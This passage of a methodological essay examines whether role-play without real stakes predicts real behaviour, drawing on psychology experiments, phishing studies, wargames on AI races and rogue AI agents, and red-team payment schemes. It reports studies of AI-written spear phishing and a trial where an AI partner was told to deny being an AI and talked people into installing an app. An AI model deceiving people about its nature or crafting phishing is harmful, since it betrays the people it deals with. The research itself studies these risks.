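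Movahedi doubted that similar behaviour has similar causes. Mixon saw men pretend to press a switch and concluded that they were obeying authority, but they might only have been acting. The rules for guarding a prison may also differ from the rules for playing a guard. A real guard can do the job well by doing nothing all day, which would spoil an actor's scene.

Supporters also pointed out that role-players can become so involved that they grow tense or angry, or even tremble. Movahedi accepted this but thought it proved little, because people can become emotional for reasons other than the one under study. An AI-box gatekeeper who loses track of time is absorbed, but perhaps in a story or a contest rather than in protecting the world.

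Mixon's results may also resemble Milgram's because many of Milgram's own participants thought the shocks were fake. If so, Mixon was partly comparing two groups who believed that nobody was suffering, and the similarity between them would be little evidence of how people behave when the suffering is real.

Even if role-players in one experiment behaved exactly like people in the real situation, role-players in the next might not. The only sure way to check is to observe both groups, and researchers who can observe the real situation have little need for role-play.

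### Imagined harm and real harm

Psychologists have compared imagined and real choices for some mild kinds of harm. In *What we say and what we do*, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) used a task in which people could profit by letting someone else suffer painful electric shocks, or give up money to prevent them. Some participants imagined the choice and others made it for real. The researchers also asked a separate group whether real stakes would make people more or less likely to avoid harming someone. They expected this group to say "more likely" and the experiment to show the opposite.

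In the experiment, people who faced the real choice were more willing to let the other person suffer for money than people who only imagined it. In a further study, giving people more details of the imaginary situation, including what they stood to gain, brought their answers closer to what people did when the choice was real. The results support Freedman's worry about relying on people's guesses about how they would behave, but they also suggest that better descriptions can make those guesses more accurate.

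These results seem to contradict Milgram's archive, where people who believed the harm was real caused less of it. This may be because Milgram's participants received their $4.50 before the shocks began, so believing in the experiment gave them a victim to worry about but no extra reward for hurting him. In the later experiment, the victim and the reward became real together, and the reward influenced people more. Someone guarding a real AI could face both a danger to the world and a bribe.

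In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) adapted the trolley problem for a laboratory experiment. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. They showed participants two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. A painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. No mouse received a shock. Of those who thought the situation was real, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined it.

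People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas also failed to predict what they did with the mice. People who faced the real cages were more willing to harm an animal deliberately, but they did so to spare five others, so whether their choices were less moral depends on the standard. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* warns against assuming that people who act in such dilemmas follow one moral theory and people who don't act follow another. Some may have pressed the button because doing nothing in front of a button felt wrong. Like Milgram's, this experiment depended on people believing the stakes were real, so doubts about the shock could have made pressing easier.

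Missing stakes can also change a comparison between conditions. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, examined whether people judge an action differently depending on the role of the person who performs it. When they moved the trolley problem to a more familiar setting but kept it hypothetical, the effect of the role reversed. The reversal disappeared when people in the laboratory judged someone's real decisions. A researcher who used only that hypothetical version would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how roles affect moral judgement.

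What people say and what they do can differ even when nothing real is at stake. In the version of the trolley problem where saving five people means pushing a large man off a footbridge, most people say they disapprove of pushing him. *Virtual Morality* (2016) put people into such dilemmas in virtual reality and had them act. These participants were more willing to kill one person to save several than people who only judged the action, although nobody's life was at stake in either case. Volunteers asked whether they would release an AI may therefore answer differently from how they would decide at a terminal, even if the AI is equally imaginary both times.

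## People who play the victim of a fraud or attack

Computer security researchers can't ethically steal a volunteer's password to find out how easily she gives it away, so they usually lend her an invented person's account and ask her to protect it. She loses nothing if that account is compromised, so she may guard it less carefully than her own. One experiment tested this with bank customers.

### An invented account and a real one

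Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of a single bank around the Harvard campus, most of them students, and paid them $25 each. Nineteen played a doctor banking online and logged in with the doctor's details. Another 20 played the same doctor but also read that the doctor wanted to protect the password. The other 28 used their own accounts.

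Everyone logged in once as normal. The next three logins contained increasingly plain signs that someone might be intercepting the connection. First, the padlock and the "https" in the address bar disappeared. Then a misspelled notice about an upgrade also replaced the personal image each customer had chosen when signing up. The bank had repeatedly warned them not to log in without that image. Finally, the browser showed a full-page warning about a possible attempt to trick them and recommended closing the site.

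The researchers secretly kept every connection secure, so people using their own accounts believed their passwords were at risk when they weren't. The table shows how many people entered a password anyway.

| Sign of attack | Role-players | Role-players with a security hint | Own-account users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| No personal image | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
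| Warning page | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

At the warning page, 63% of all role-players entered the password, compared with 36% of people using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many signs they ignored before refusing to log in. Role-players as a whole scored significantly worse than own-account users (P = 0.037), but those who had received no hint did not differ significantly from own-account users (P = 0.184). The second comparison is cleaner, because role-players who received the hint differed from own-account users in their instructions as well as in whose account they used.

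The hint did not seem to make people more careful. Those who received it entered the password more often than the other role-players, though the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.489). The researchers suggest that the hint may have been too subtle, or that the extra paragraph about the doctor may have made the exercise feel more like fiction.

Using real accounts made little difference until the danger was obvious. All 27 participants who used their own accounts ignored the missing padlock, and nearly all ignored the missing image. Similarly, in the Nairobi study, a large bonus made students work longer on problems they still couldn't solve. Having savings at risk gives people more reason to heed a warning, but it doesn't necessarily help them notice a subtle one.

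Role-play also made the warning page look less effective. It stopped 37% of the role-players and 64% of the own-account users, including two who had already refused when the image vanished. A browser company that tested the page only on role-players might have dropped a useful safeguard. It makes sense that a warning about a possible loss has less influence on people who have nothing at stake.

### How firm the result is

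The groups were small, so the effect of role-play could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The gap between 22 of 35 role-players and 8 of 22 own-account users is about 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 52. For the role-players without the hint, the gap is 19 points, with an interval from −11 to 50.

The result also depends on how three participants are classified. The researchers dropped participants whose reports of what they did conflicted with the computer's record, which left 57 of 67 for the main analysis. Those dropped included three own-account users who said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, although the computer had recorded no password. If all three refused, 32% of the own-account users entered a password, and the difference from the role-players at that page is significant (p = 0.04, two-sided Fisher exact test). If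 all three entered one, the figure is 44% and the difference is not significant (p = 0.19).

Another 21 people volunteered but did not take part in the full experiment. Three refused to sign the consent form because they were worried about their banking data, and five said they couldn't remember their passwords or security answers, though some of those five may have been making a polite excuse. The role-players had the doctor's password on a sheet of paper, so only the own-account group may have lost people to forgotten passwords. If the most cautious customers left in this way, the remaining own-account users were unusually trusting, and the experiment understates the effect of role-play.

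A few role-players logged in to their own accounts by mistake, and the researchers still counted them as role-players. This too would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

Everyone saw the signs of attack in the same order, which allows a fair comparison between the groups but not between the signs. By the time people reached the warning page, two earlier signs might have made them suspicious, or two uneventful logins might have reassured them. The experiment therefore cannot measure how many would have ignored the warning page if they had seen it first.

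### Were the own-account users too trusting?

The researcher Andrew Patrick liked the experiment but thought its setting had made everyone reckless, including people who used their own accounts. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), he pointed out that the recruitment flyers had invited people to help make online banking better, so anyone who refused to log in would be failing to help as well as leaving a task unfinished. These demand characteristics encouraged participants to enter their passwords, as did the university's authority. The danger also grew in small steps, which can lead people to take risks they would refuse if they met the worst one first.

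Patrick also objected that nobody had checked whether participants felt they were taking a risk. A reader who worked with Dhamija and had reviewed the paper replied that this missed the point, because the study had found that people failed to perceive the risk. The reader also doubted that the experiment had lost many cautious people, since only three of the 88 who came forward had mentioned privacy, and someone who dislikes being watched while using the bank's website isn't necessarily good at spotting a fake one.

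The reply is right that people often overlook online risks, but it doesn't address the effect of being in a laboratory. A customer might ignore a warning at Harvard because she trusts the researchers, but heed the same warning at home. If many customers did this, the 36% figure overestimates how many would ignore the warning in ordinary life.

The role-players' 63% would then be even further from the truth. Suppose 20% of customers would ignore the warning at home. Then 63% would be 43 points too high, but the experiment shows a gap of only 26 points between the two groups. Both groups sat in the same classroom, so comparing them can't reveal any error that the classroom caused in both.

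The laboratory may also have made people more careful. Schechter and colleagues note that participants knew someone was observing them and might have guessed that the study was about security. Participants had no bill to pay before a deadline, and very few had seen that kind of warning page before, whereas people who see warnings every day learn to click through them. Patrick may well be right about the overall direction, but he bases his argument on how research participants generally behave, not on measurements from this study.

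### Browser warnings and passwords

Some later evidence supports him. *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011) describes how LERSSE, a research group at the University of British Columbia, repeated a 2008 experiment on browser warnings with a more representative group of people, who could use their preferred browser. Participants said they would behave very differently in everyday life than they had in the laboratory, and attributed the difference to the laboratory's safety. However, someone who has just ignored a warning in front of a researcher has a motive to say she would normally be more careful.

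Patrick had proposed hiding the login inside another task, such as drawing up an investment plan that required people to check their bank balance. Cranor's *Real humans, simulated attacks* describes a 2008 phishing experiment that used a similar disguise. Participants thought they were in a study of online shopping and bought paper clips from Amazon. While they answered questions about shopping, the researchers sent them a fake message about a delayed order. Most of them fell for it when they checked their email for the receipt. One defended the false web address as genuine. Some closed the browser when a warning appeared, then went back to the email and clicked the link again.

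These shoppers weren't playing a role, and they were expecting an email about a purchase they had actually made, so their mistakes are better evidence about real victims than those of someone pretending to be a doctor. But Cranor, a specialist in how people use security tools, points out that even when a study hides its purpose in this way, participants are still following its instructions. They also still trust the people running it.

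Role-play seems to work better for choosing passwords. In online experiments with more than 50,000 participants in total, Cranor and colleagues asked people to imagine that attackers had broken into their email provider and that they needed a new password. Nothing of value depended on the password, but the instructions asked participants to treat it as they would their real one, and they had to use it again two days later.

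*Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) examined the passwords that members of a university used to log in to its systems, to find out what people choose when something is at stake. Researchers rarely get access to passwords for such valuable accounts. Cranor cites this work as evidence that passwords made up for a study are similar to real ones.

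This may be because most people have a habitual way of making up passwords and use it whether or not the account matters. Participants also had to remember the password in the experiment, as they would in life. Deciding whether to trust a suspicious page depends much more on what could go wrong than choosing a password does. A similarity between two large collections of passwords doesn't prove that each participant behaved as usual, since some may have been lazier than normal and others more careful.

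Small payments can't easily replace the missing risk. Kelley and Bertenthal (2015), in *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, asked 173 people online to judge 16 simulated websites, half of them unsafe, for a bonus that shrank as time passed. Participants lost 10 seconds for logging in to an unsafe site and 20 for refusing to log in to a safe one. Someone who couldn't tell the sites apart would therefore lose 5 seconds on average by logging in and 10 by refusing. Logging in was the better choice unless the chance that a site was unsafe was above two in three.

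Participants strongly tended to log in. Even the 32 who knew most about security were right about only 59% of the unsafe sites, compared with 88% of the safe ones. Kelley and Bertenthal acknowledge that time pressure may have increased the errors. The penalties probably increased them too, because they were nearly the reverse of those in real life, where wrongly trusting a website can do far more harm than wrongly avoiding one.

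### When people know they are being tested

Role-play usually makes people careless, but knowing that a study is about security can make them more careful than usual. Schechter and colleagues describe an experiment by Whalen and Inkpen that shows both effects. Participants used invented login and credit card details, and because the data wasn't theirs, many didn't check whether pages were secure. In the second half, the researchers told them to behave securely, and they began to check. The direct instruction evidently worked, although a hint about a fictional doctor's worries did not.

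The two distortions can occur in the same study. Schechter and colleagues describe another experiment in which people played the personal assistant of "John Smith" and had to protect his passwords. They had learned to use a toolbar that detected fake websites, but they still fell for the fake sites 34% of the time. The training should have made them more alert than ordinary users, but guarding somebody else's passwords should have made them less alert. Without a comparison group that had something to lose, we can't tell whether 34% overstates or understates how often ordinary users would be fooled.

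Researchers can keep participants from acting or being on their guard by not telling them about the study. Jagatic and colleagues sent phishing emails to students who had not agreed to take part. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. These figures are unusually realistic, but many of the students were angry and felt violated when they found out, which is a serious reason not to run such experiments routinely.

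### AI-written phishing

Experiments with AI-written phishing differ widely in how much the targets know, and those in which the targets know least come closest to measuring what a criminal could achieve.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people. Their system searched the web for information about each address and wrote a message based on what it found. The company Fame Systems, in its account of the research, *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), reports that the recipients worked at a German university and that personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. The recipients were not playing a role and presumably took the emails for ordinary messages unless something looked wrong.

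*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment whose participants knew they were in a study but not that it was about phishing. AI-written emails had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails written by human experts, and AI emails written with a person's help reached 56%.

According to an earlier report of the same experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, participants had signed up for a $5 gift card or donation and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers didn't mention phishing or that they were recording clicks, because this would have made people suspicious. But the cover story may have made participants less suspicious than usual, since it gave them a reason to expect interesting emails from strangers and to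 assume that a university had approved them.

That expectation can't explain the whole result, because the control group had the same cover story and mostly didn't click. It could still have made the well-written emails more tempting than they would be in an ordinary inbox. Each group also had only about 25 people, so 54% is compatible with a true rate from about a third to three-quarters. Clicking led only to a survey, and someone who clicks out of curiosity might still refuse to enter a password or send money.

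The AI wrote to each person using a detailed profile, while the human experts sent their whole group one message about a research project. The equal click rates therefore don't prove that the AI would be as persuasive as the experts if both had the same information.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants to judge emails without having to act on them. The researchers paid 70 people $5 to rate five emails for qualities such as suspiciousness, without mentioning AI-generated phishing. People who saw real phishing emails from an industry archive rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless emails, while those who saw AI-written phishing emails rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. The second result is striking because a question about suspiciousness probably puts people on their guard. But these ratings don't measure how many people would have clicked.

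In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers knew from the start that every email was simulated phishing. They gave details of their jobs, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote messages with four levels of personal detail. At the highest level, a message could mention a real colleague and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each message was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

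Each extra level of detail raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28%, which roughly doubles them over the three steps from the lowest level to the highest. The effect is in the same direction as the near-tripling of clicks in the field experiment. The sizes aren't comparable, because the messages and people differed and even the least personal emails in the survey mentioned the participant's workplace.

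Participants in the survey often explained their distrust by pointing to details that were wrong, vague or out of place in an email. Someone who knows that an email is fake has reason to look for such flaws, which a busy worker may never notice. The survey also had no option to ignore the message, which is probably what many people do with a dubious email. Francia and colleagues are careful to call the choices "click intention", not clicks. They chose an open survey because a field experiment would have meant sending real workplaces deceptive messages that named people's colleagues.

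### A week with an AI scammer

A phishing email can succeed through a moment's inattention, but a romance-baiting scam has to hold the victim's trust for weeks. Participants in the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. They agreed to text two partners for at least 15 minutes each a day, and didn't know that one was an AI with instructions to deny being one. The conversations were strictly platonic, and only the two partners were playing a role.

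On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partner with 18%, or about ten people against four. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some of the difference may reflect which app people wanted. But participants also trusted the AI significantly more and sent it most of their messages.

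But their willingness to install the app may have come partly from trust in the university rather than in the AI. Installing the app also cost nothing, whereas a real scam ends with a demand for savings. The 46% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would hand over money, and is probably too high.

Real scammers also have advantages that the researchers lacked. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations and found that scammers look for lonely, responsive people with money and quickly drop anyone who seems doubtful. Scammers also let victims withdraw some early "profits" before asking for larger investments. The trial's volunteers were not selected this way and received no early payouts. A criminal's AI might therefore succeed with a larger share of its chosen victims than the trial suggests, even though those victims have far more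 to lose.

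## People who play AI creators, officials and attackers

Volunteers who play phishing victims can draw on their own experience of email, but hardly anyone has run an AI company or advised a president during a cyberattack. People who play these roles therefore have to imagine the job as well as the stakes, usually in a simulation game. The Prussian military developed such games in the late 18th century to teach strategy, and governments now use them to prepare for crises involving AI.

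### How a simulation game works

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, lists four ingredients of a wargame: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. A tabletop exercise is a lighter version in which small groups talk through a crisis. Instructors usually give every team the same prompts, and each team works out its own response (Borchers and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*).

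Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop AI, combines government and company roles. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* describes an early version in which eight players played the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent.

Players first read a sheet about their character and another about their organisation. In each turn, which covers a year or two, they negotiate with one another and then choose public and secret actions, such as regulating a product or spying on a rival. The facilitator decides what happens as a result, a step known as adjudication. Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds, and a laboratory that assigns more of its limited "talent" to a project gets more dice. The facilitator then announces the new state of the world before the next turn. Games in the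 series usually last four to eight turns. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals any secrets, and players discuss how well they met their character's goals and which rulings they disagreed with.

More recent games typically have four teams and take four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game but that "it just doesn't work".

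The stakes in the fiction come from the briefing, which gives players something to protect, such as a country or a company's lead, and from each announcement of what they have lost through their choices. The facilitator therefore decides how serious the consequences of recklessness are. If a company releases an unsafe system and the facilitator announces only a mild scandal, everyone at the table learns that they can release unsafe systems without losing much.

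The real rewards are different. One is enjoyment, since most players of the early games said they would like to play again. Another is winning, since the debrief compares results with goals. A third is reputation in the room, which may matter a good deal to an official playing a minister in front of colleagues. But a bold proposal that impresses colleagues in a game could end a real minister's career.

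The organisers of the early games also told players to be realistic but not too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. This is sensible, because real leaders sometimes do surprising things. But a player has many unlikely actions to choose from, and may well pick the most exciting one.

### Do role-played decisions predict real ones?

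When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a rival company, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the competing firms. The executives behaved so differently from how they expected the market to work that the company ignored the result. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, quotes a manager who later admitted that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

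One success proves little, since people are more likely to retell an exercise that came true. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong had collected more systematic evidence. His *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* reports that, across five real situations, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by experts relying on their own judgement.

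Green combined much of Armstrong's data with new experiments to cover six real conflicts. Role-players, mostly university students, each read their own role before reading about the conflict. They then met in groups, in character, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Other people read about the same conflicts and picked the most likely outcome from a list. Green also emailed 558 specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and 21 made predictions.

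| Conflict | Picking at random | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and a government, over financial support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer's proposal for commercial cooperation | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
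| A drug company's board and its customers | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses and their managers, over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen only once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. It beat the game theorists in five of the six. Counting only the number of wins, a result at least that good would happen by chance about 11% of the time. A follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research, and found that role-play was right 62% of the time and game theorists 31%.

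These are the best results in favour of role-play without real stakes. The students had next to nothing to lose, unlike the people in the original disputes, yet they usually reached the same decision. One reason may be that a role makes people partisan even when they gain nothing from it. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute, half as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. Their estimates of a fair judgement diverged because each side interpreted the material in its own favour. A conflict between two biased groups can then develop much as the real one did. Someone who only tries to imagine both sides has to work out these reactions alone.

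Payment didn't obviously matter either. In the steel company's case, five of the eight groups whose members were paid NZ$25 (about US$10) reached the real decision, as did five of the nine unpaid groups. That is far too few groups to rule out a difference. Paid members also received the same fee whatever they decided, and Green had given the leading roles in their groups to "natural leaders" and people good with numbers.

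The hit rates are uncertain, partly because the 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts. If those six are treated as a random sample, the average hit rate for similar conflicts could be between about 43% and 84%. Armstrong supplied 119 of the role-plays and already favoured the method. The people who wrote the descriptions may also have known how each dispute ended and unintentionally emphasised the facts that mattered. This could have inflated role-play's hit rate, but it can't easily explain why role-play did best, because it would have helped all the forecasters.

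Critics have mostly argued about whether the contest was fair to game theory. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Green replied to other commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns did not threaten the conclusion. Armstrong, in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), thought the design had favoured the game theorists. He also noted that the drug company's case, the game theorists' one clear success, did not involve an interaction between opposing sides. Without that case, 28% of the game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 61% of the role-play forecasts.

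For AI research, how often role-play predicts correctly matters more than whether it beats game theory. Its predictions were wrong more than a third of the time, in disputes where a researcher could list all the possible decisions in advance. A government facing a rogue AI would have no such list. The disputes were also about pay, contracts and investments, where people may know fairly well how others behave.

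### Wargames as experiments

A researcher who runs a wargame once can't tell what caused the result. If the players start a nuclear war, the reason might be the weapons in the scenario or one aggressive player. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues therefore argued for experimental wargames, which researchers repeat many times while changing one feature.

Two members of that team, Reddie and Goldblum, put the idea into practice with an online game called SIGNAL. *Evidence of the unthinkable* uses the game to test whether countries become more willing to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, designed for more limited effects. Players used nuclear weapons slightly more often in the 216 games in which both sides had tailored weapons than in the 210 games without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

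Repeating a game in this way removes the influence of an unusual player, but not interactive hypothetical bias. Leaders might be tempted by a smaller weapon because it would kill fewer people. Players who don't mind destroying an imaginary city don't have that reason, so the missing stakes could hide a real effect.

Political scientists are still working out how to use these games. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues see them as a unique opportunity to study how people make decisions, but say scholars have had little guidance on the method. In a lecture for ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, Andrew Reddie listed weaknesses that include poor replication, unrepresentative players, the umpire's influence and the sponsor's interests. He also listed the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" players as an open question.

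Researchers can't recruit hundreds of real officials for every experiment, although Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, gathered 580 players for a game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. In Green's experiments, two groups of professional negotiators, managers and mediators played the nurses' dispute for an hour and a half without agreeing, while student groups typically finished within an hour. Afterwards, both professional groups named the real settlement as the most likely result, and 16 of the 20 student groups had reached it. The professionals may have bargained harder because they understood the consequences of conceding, but two groups are too few to tell.

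A related worry is that players escalate conflicts more readily than leaders do. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons appear in so many scenarios when no country has used one since 1945, and suggests that planners leave out the political difficulty of the decision. Players don't have to face voters and allies afterwards, as a real president would. But people who write scenarios often want to study what happens after a nuclear strike, so they may include one whether or not it is likely. The frequency of nuclear use in scenarios is therefore weak evidence about how the players themselves behave.

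Players in the last round of a game have no retaliation to fear, so they may attack recklessly just to see what happens. The SIGNAL team checked for this by repeating its analysis without the last round, and the result held. Nobody can do the more important check of comparing the results with reality. Only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, at a time when no other country had any, as Popular Science notes in *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*.

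### Would players pause or shut down an AI?

In almost all the early sessions of Intelligence Rising, players put all the resources they could spare into developing more advanced AI, even when they couldn't see a use for the advances or even when earlier ones had already caused trouble. This is worrying if real laboratories would do the same, and commercial competition gives them a reason to. But the game gave players a chart of technologies to unlock. They probably wanted to see what was at the end of it, and pausing would have made the game less interesting.

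The organisers also noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but few knew this about the head of an AI laboratory. Players' decisions to release a system may therefore reflect guesses about such people. A real chief executive could earn a fortune from a release or face ruin if it went wrong. Players have neither incentive, and it isn't obvious which absence matters more.

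*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) discusses the limitations of the game as a wargame separately from the limitations of the study. The distinction is useful because even an accurate record of what players did can be a poor guide to what governments would do.

RAND's exercises for officials and analysts involve less acting. In the four runs about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues asked for "light roleplay". Participants represented the interests of their assigned office but were free to depart from them, and they needed no preparation for the two-hour session. They learned in the first half that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and in the second that AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

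Every group wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected, and every group doubted that the government could do it. The doubt is the more reliable finding, because whether a shutdown plan exists doesn't depend on how frightened participants are. People who know their own departments can notice that a plan is missing even when nothing real is at stake. Their wish to shut systems down is harder to interpret, because an order that cut off power or water could kill people, and nobody in the room would have had to answer for the deaths. Participants did consider the wider effects, and asked for estimates of them.

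The mix of players also limits what we can learn about leaders from the runs. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former senior officials who might sit on the real committee. One run included none of these officials, and another consisted entirely of people from government. The organisers made small changes to the scenario between runs, so any difference between the groups could have several causes.

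*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and harming a national champion. The officials discussed these consequences at length, which suggests that experienced people bring some political caution into a game. But they only had to discuss the embarrassment that a real minister would suffer.

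People can decide quickly when they don't have to live with the result. In a RAND Europe game about AI in healthcare, players acted as policymakers choosing between strict, moderate and minimal regulation. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* reports that they typically agreed within minutes. Real regulators have to deal with companies and patients who will gain or lose from the rules and are unlikely to settle so fast.

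Games may also make players too willing to speed up AI development, because they don't have to raise the money for it or live near the power stations it needs. In another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches human abilities, and an American company that claims to have already built it asks Washington for help. According to RAND's report, participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, which may have been the right advice.

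Sometimes the designers, rather than the players, effectively decide that there will be a pause. In one session of a tabletop exercise called AI Futures, they made the American government far more worried and competent than they expected it to be in reality. That government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another session the worried and competent government was China's, and the AIs won easily. Such games can explore what might follow from a pause, but they aren't evidence about whether a government would order one.

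Rich Girven of RAND, whose team had by then run 52 exercises on nine scenarios, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". He also describes the sessions as a growing body of evidence about how people reason, agree and falter when technology moves too fast. This larger claim requires participants to behave somewhat as they would in a crisis. The creators of Intelligence Rising defined role-play as a way to predict, and cited research by Green and Armstrong in support. That research tested whether groups could reproduce the outcomes of ordinary disputes, and nobody has been able to test whether they can do the same for decisions about advanced AI.

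### People who play attackers

A red-team exercise needs someone to take the enemy's side. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an AI crisis game in which some participants played the Chinese government and others represented American agencies. In other exercises, experts or paid volunteers try to misuse a system so its makers can fix it.

George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says that using human experts to play adversaries is sometimes fairly effective, but also expensive, hard to expand and limited by the biases of the available analysts. The project tested whether an AI could play the adversary in a NATO wargame about the Arctic. Games with an AI player would be easier to repeat, but the AI would have no more to lose than the human experts it replaced.

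An exercise can underestimate the danger if volunteers have no prize to win or too little time, because a bored volunteer gives up on a problem that a criminal would work on for months. It can also overestimate the danger, because volunteers who don't fear arrest try things that would frighten many criminals away.

Recent trials with human targets may understate how effective human attackers are, which would make the AI look better by comparison. The experts in the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues didn't tailor their message to each person, though a criminal with money to gain might have. The human partner in the romance-baiting trial by Gressel and colleagues couldn't choose promising victims.

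### Flat pay, bonuses and bounties

Researchers can partly replace the missing prize with money. They can pay people who play attackers a flat fee, add a bonus for each success, or offer a bounty, a large reward only for those who find a serious weakness. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned these players to the three schemes, so researchers have to infer the likely differences from reasoning and from research on other tasks.

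Suppose an attacker decides each evening whether to spend another day on the problem. It is worth continuing if

p × G > c + q × F

Here p is the extra chance of success from another day, G is the gain from success, and c is what the day is worth to the attacker. The extra chance of getting caught is q, and F is the cost of the punishment. In the invented figures below, another day always adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success and costs the attacker $200.

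| Attacker | Gain from success | Expected gain (p × G) | Expected punishment (q × F) | Net value of another day | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer on a flat fee | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$200 | Stop |
| Volunteer with a $1,000 bonus | $1,000 | $20 | $0 | −$180 | Stop |
| Bounty hunter | $25,000 | $500 | $0 | $300 | Continue |
| Criminal in a safe country | $100,000 | $2,000 | $500 | $1,300 | Continue |
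| Criminal whom police would probably catch | $100,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | −$3,200 | Stop |

With these numbers, an experiment that pays the flat fee or the bonus would underestimate what the criminal in a safe country would do. One that pays the bounty would predict that criminal's choice correctly but overestimate the threat from the one who fears the police. Even a $1,000 bonus makes no difference because success is so unlikely. Paying by the day would keep the volunteer at work, though not necessarily working hard.

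The model leaves out curiosity and pride, which can keep an unpaid volunteer trying long after there is any financial reason to continue. It also assumes that more effort brings more success, which was hardly true of the students solving problems in Nairobi. A large bounty may likewise do little to help unskilled attackers succeed, and be useful mainly because it attracts skilled ones.

Each payment scheme also changes what attackers look for. If every success earns the same bonus, they have a reason to collect easy ones and ignore a serious weakness that would take weeks to find. A bounty for serious weaknesses encourages them to do the longer search. If only the first finder gets paid, someone who expects strong competition may not bother to start.

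Flat pay makes a risk easier to measure because researchers who hire 100 people know how many tried and can randomly assign half of them to use an AI. With an open bounty, researchers may hear only from the people who succeeded and not know how many others gave up. So although a bounty is better for finding out whether a weakness exists, flat pay is better for estimating how much an AI helps an ordinary attacker. That estimate applies to attackers with as much time and motivation as the participants, so researchers need to record how long each person worked.

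## AI persuasion evaluations and what their participants stood to lose

Researchers who test persuasive AI often pay both the human persuaders who compete with it and the targets they all try to persuade. A £1,000 prize for the best persuader gives the targets no stake in their own decisions. In recent studies, some targets made hypothetical choices, some wrongly believed they could give away a bonus, and others could gain or lose small amounts of real money.

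### Imagined purchases and payments

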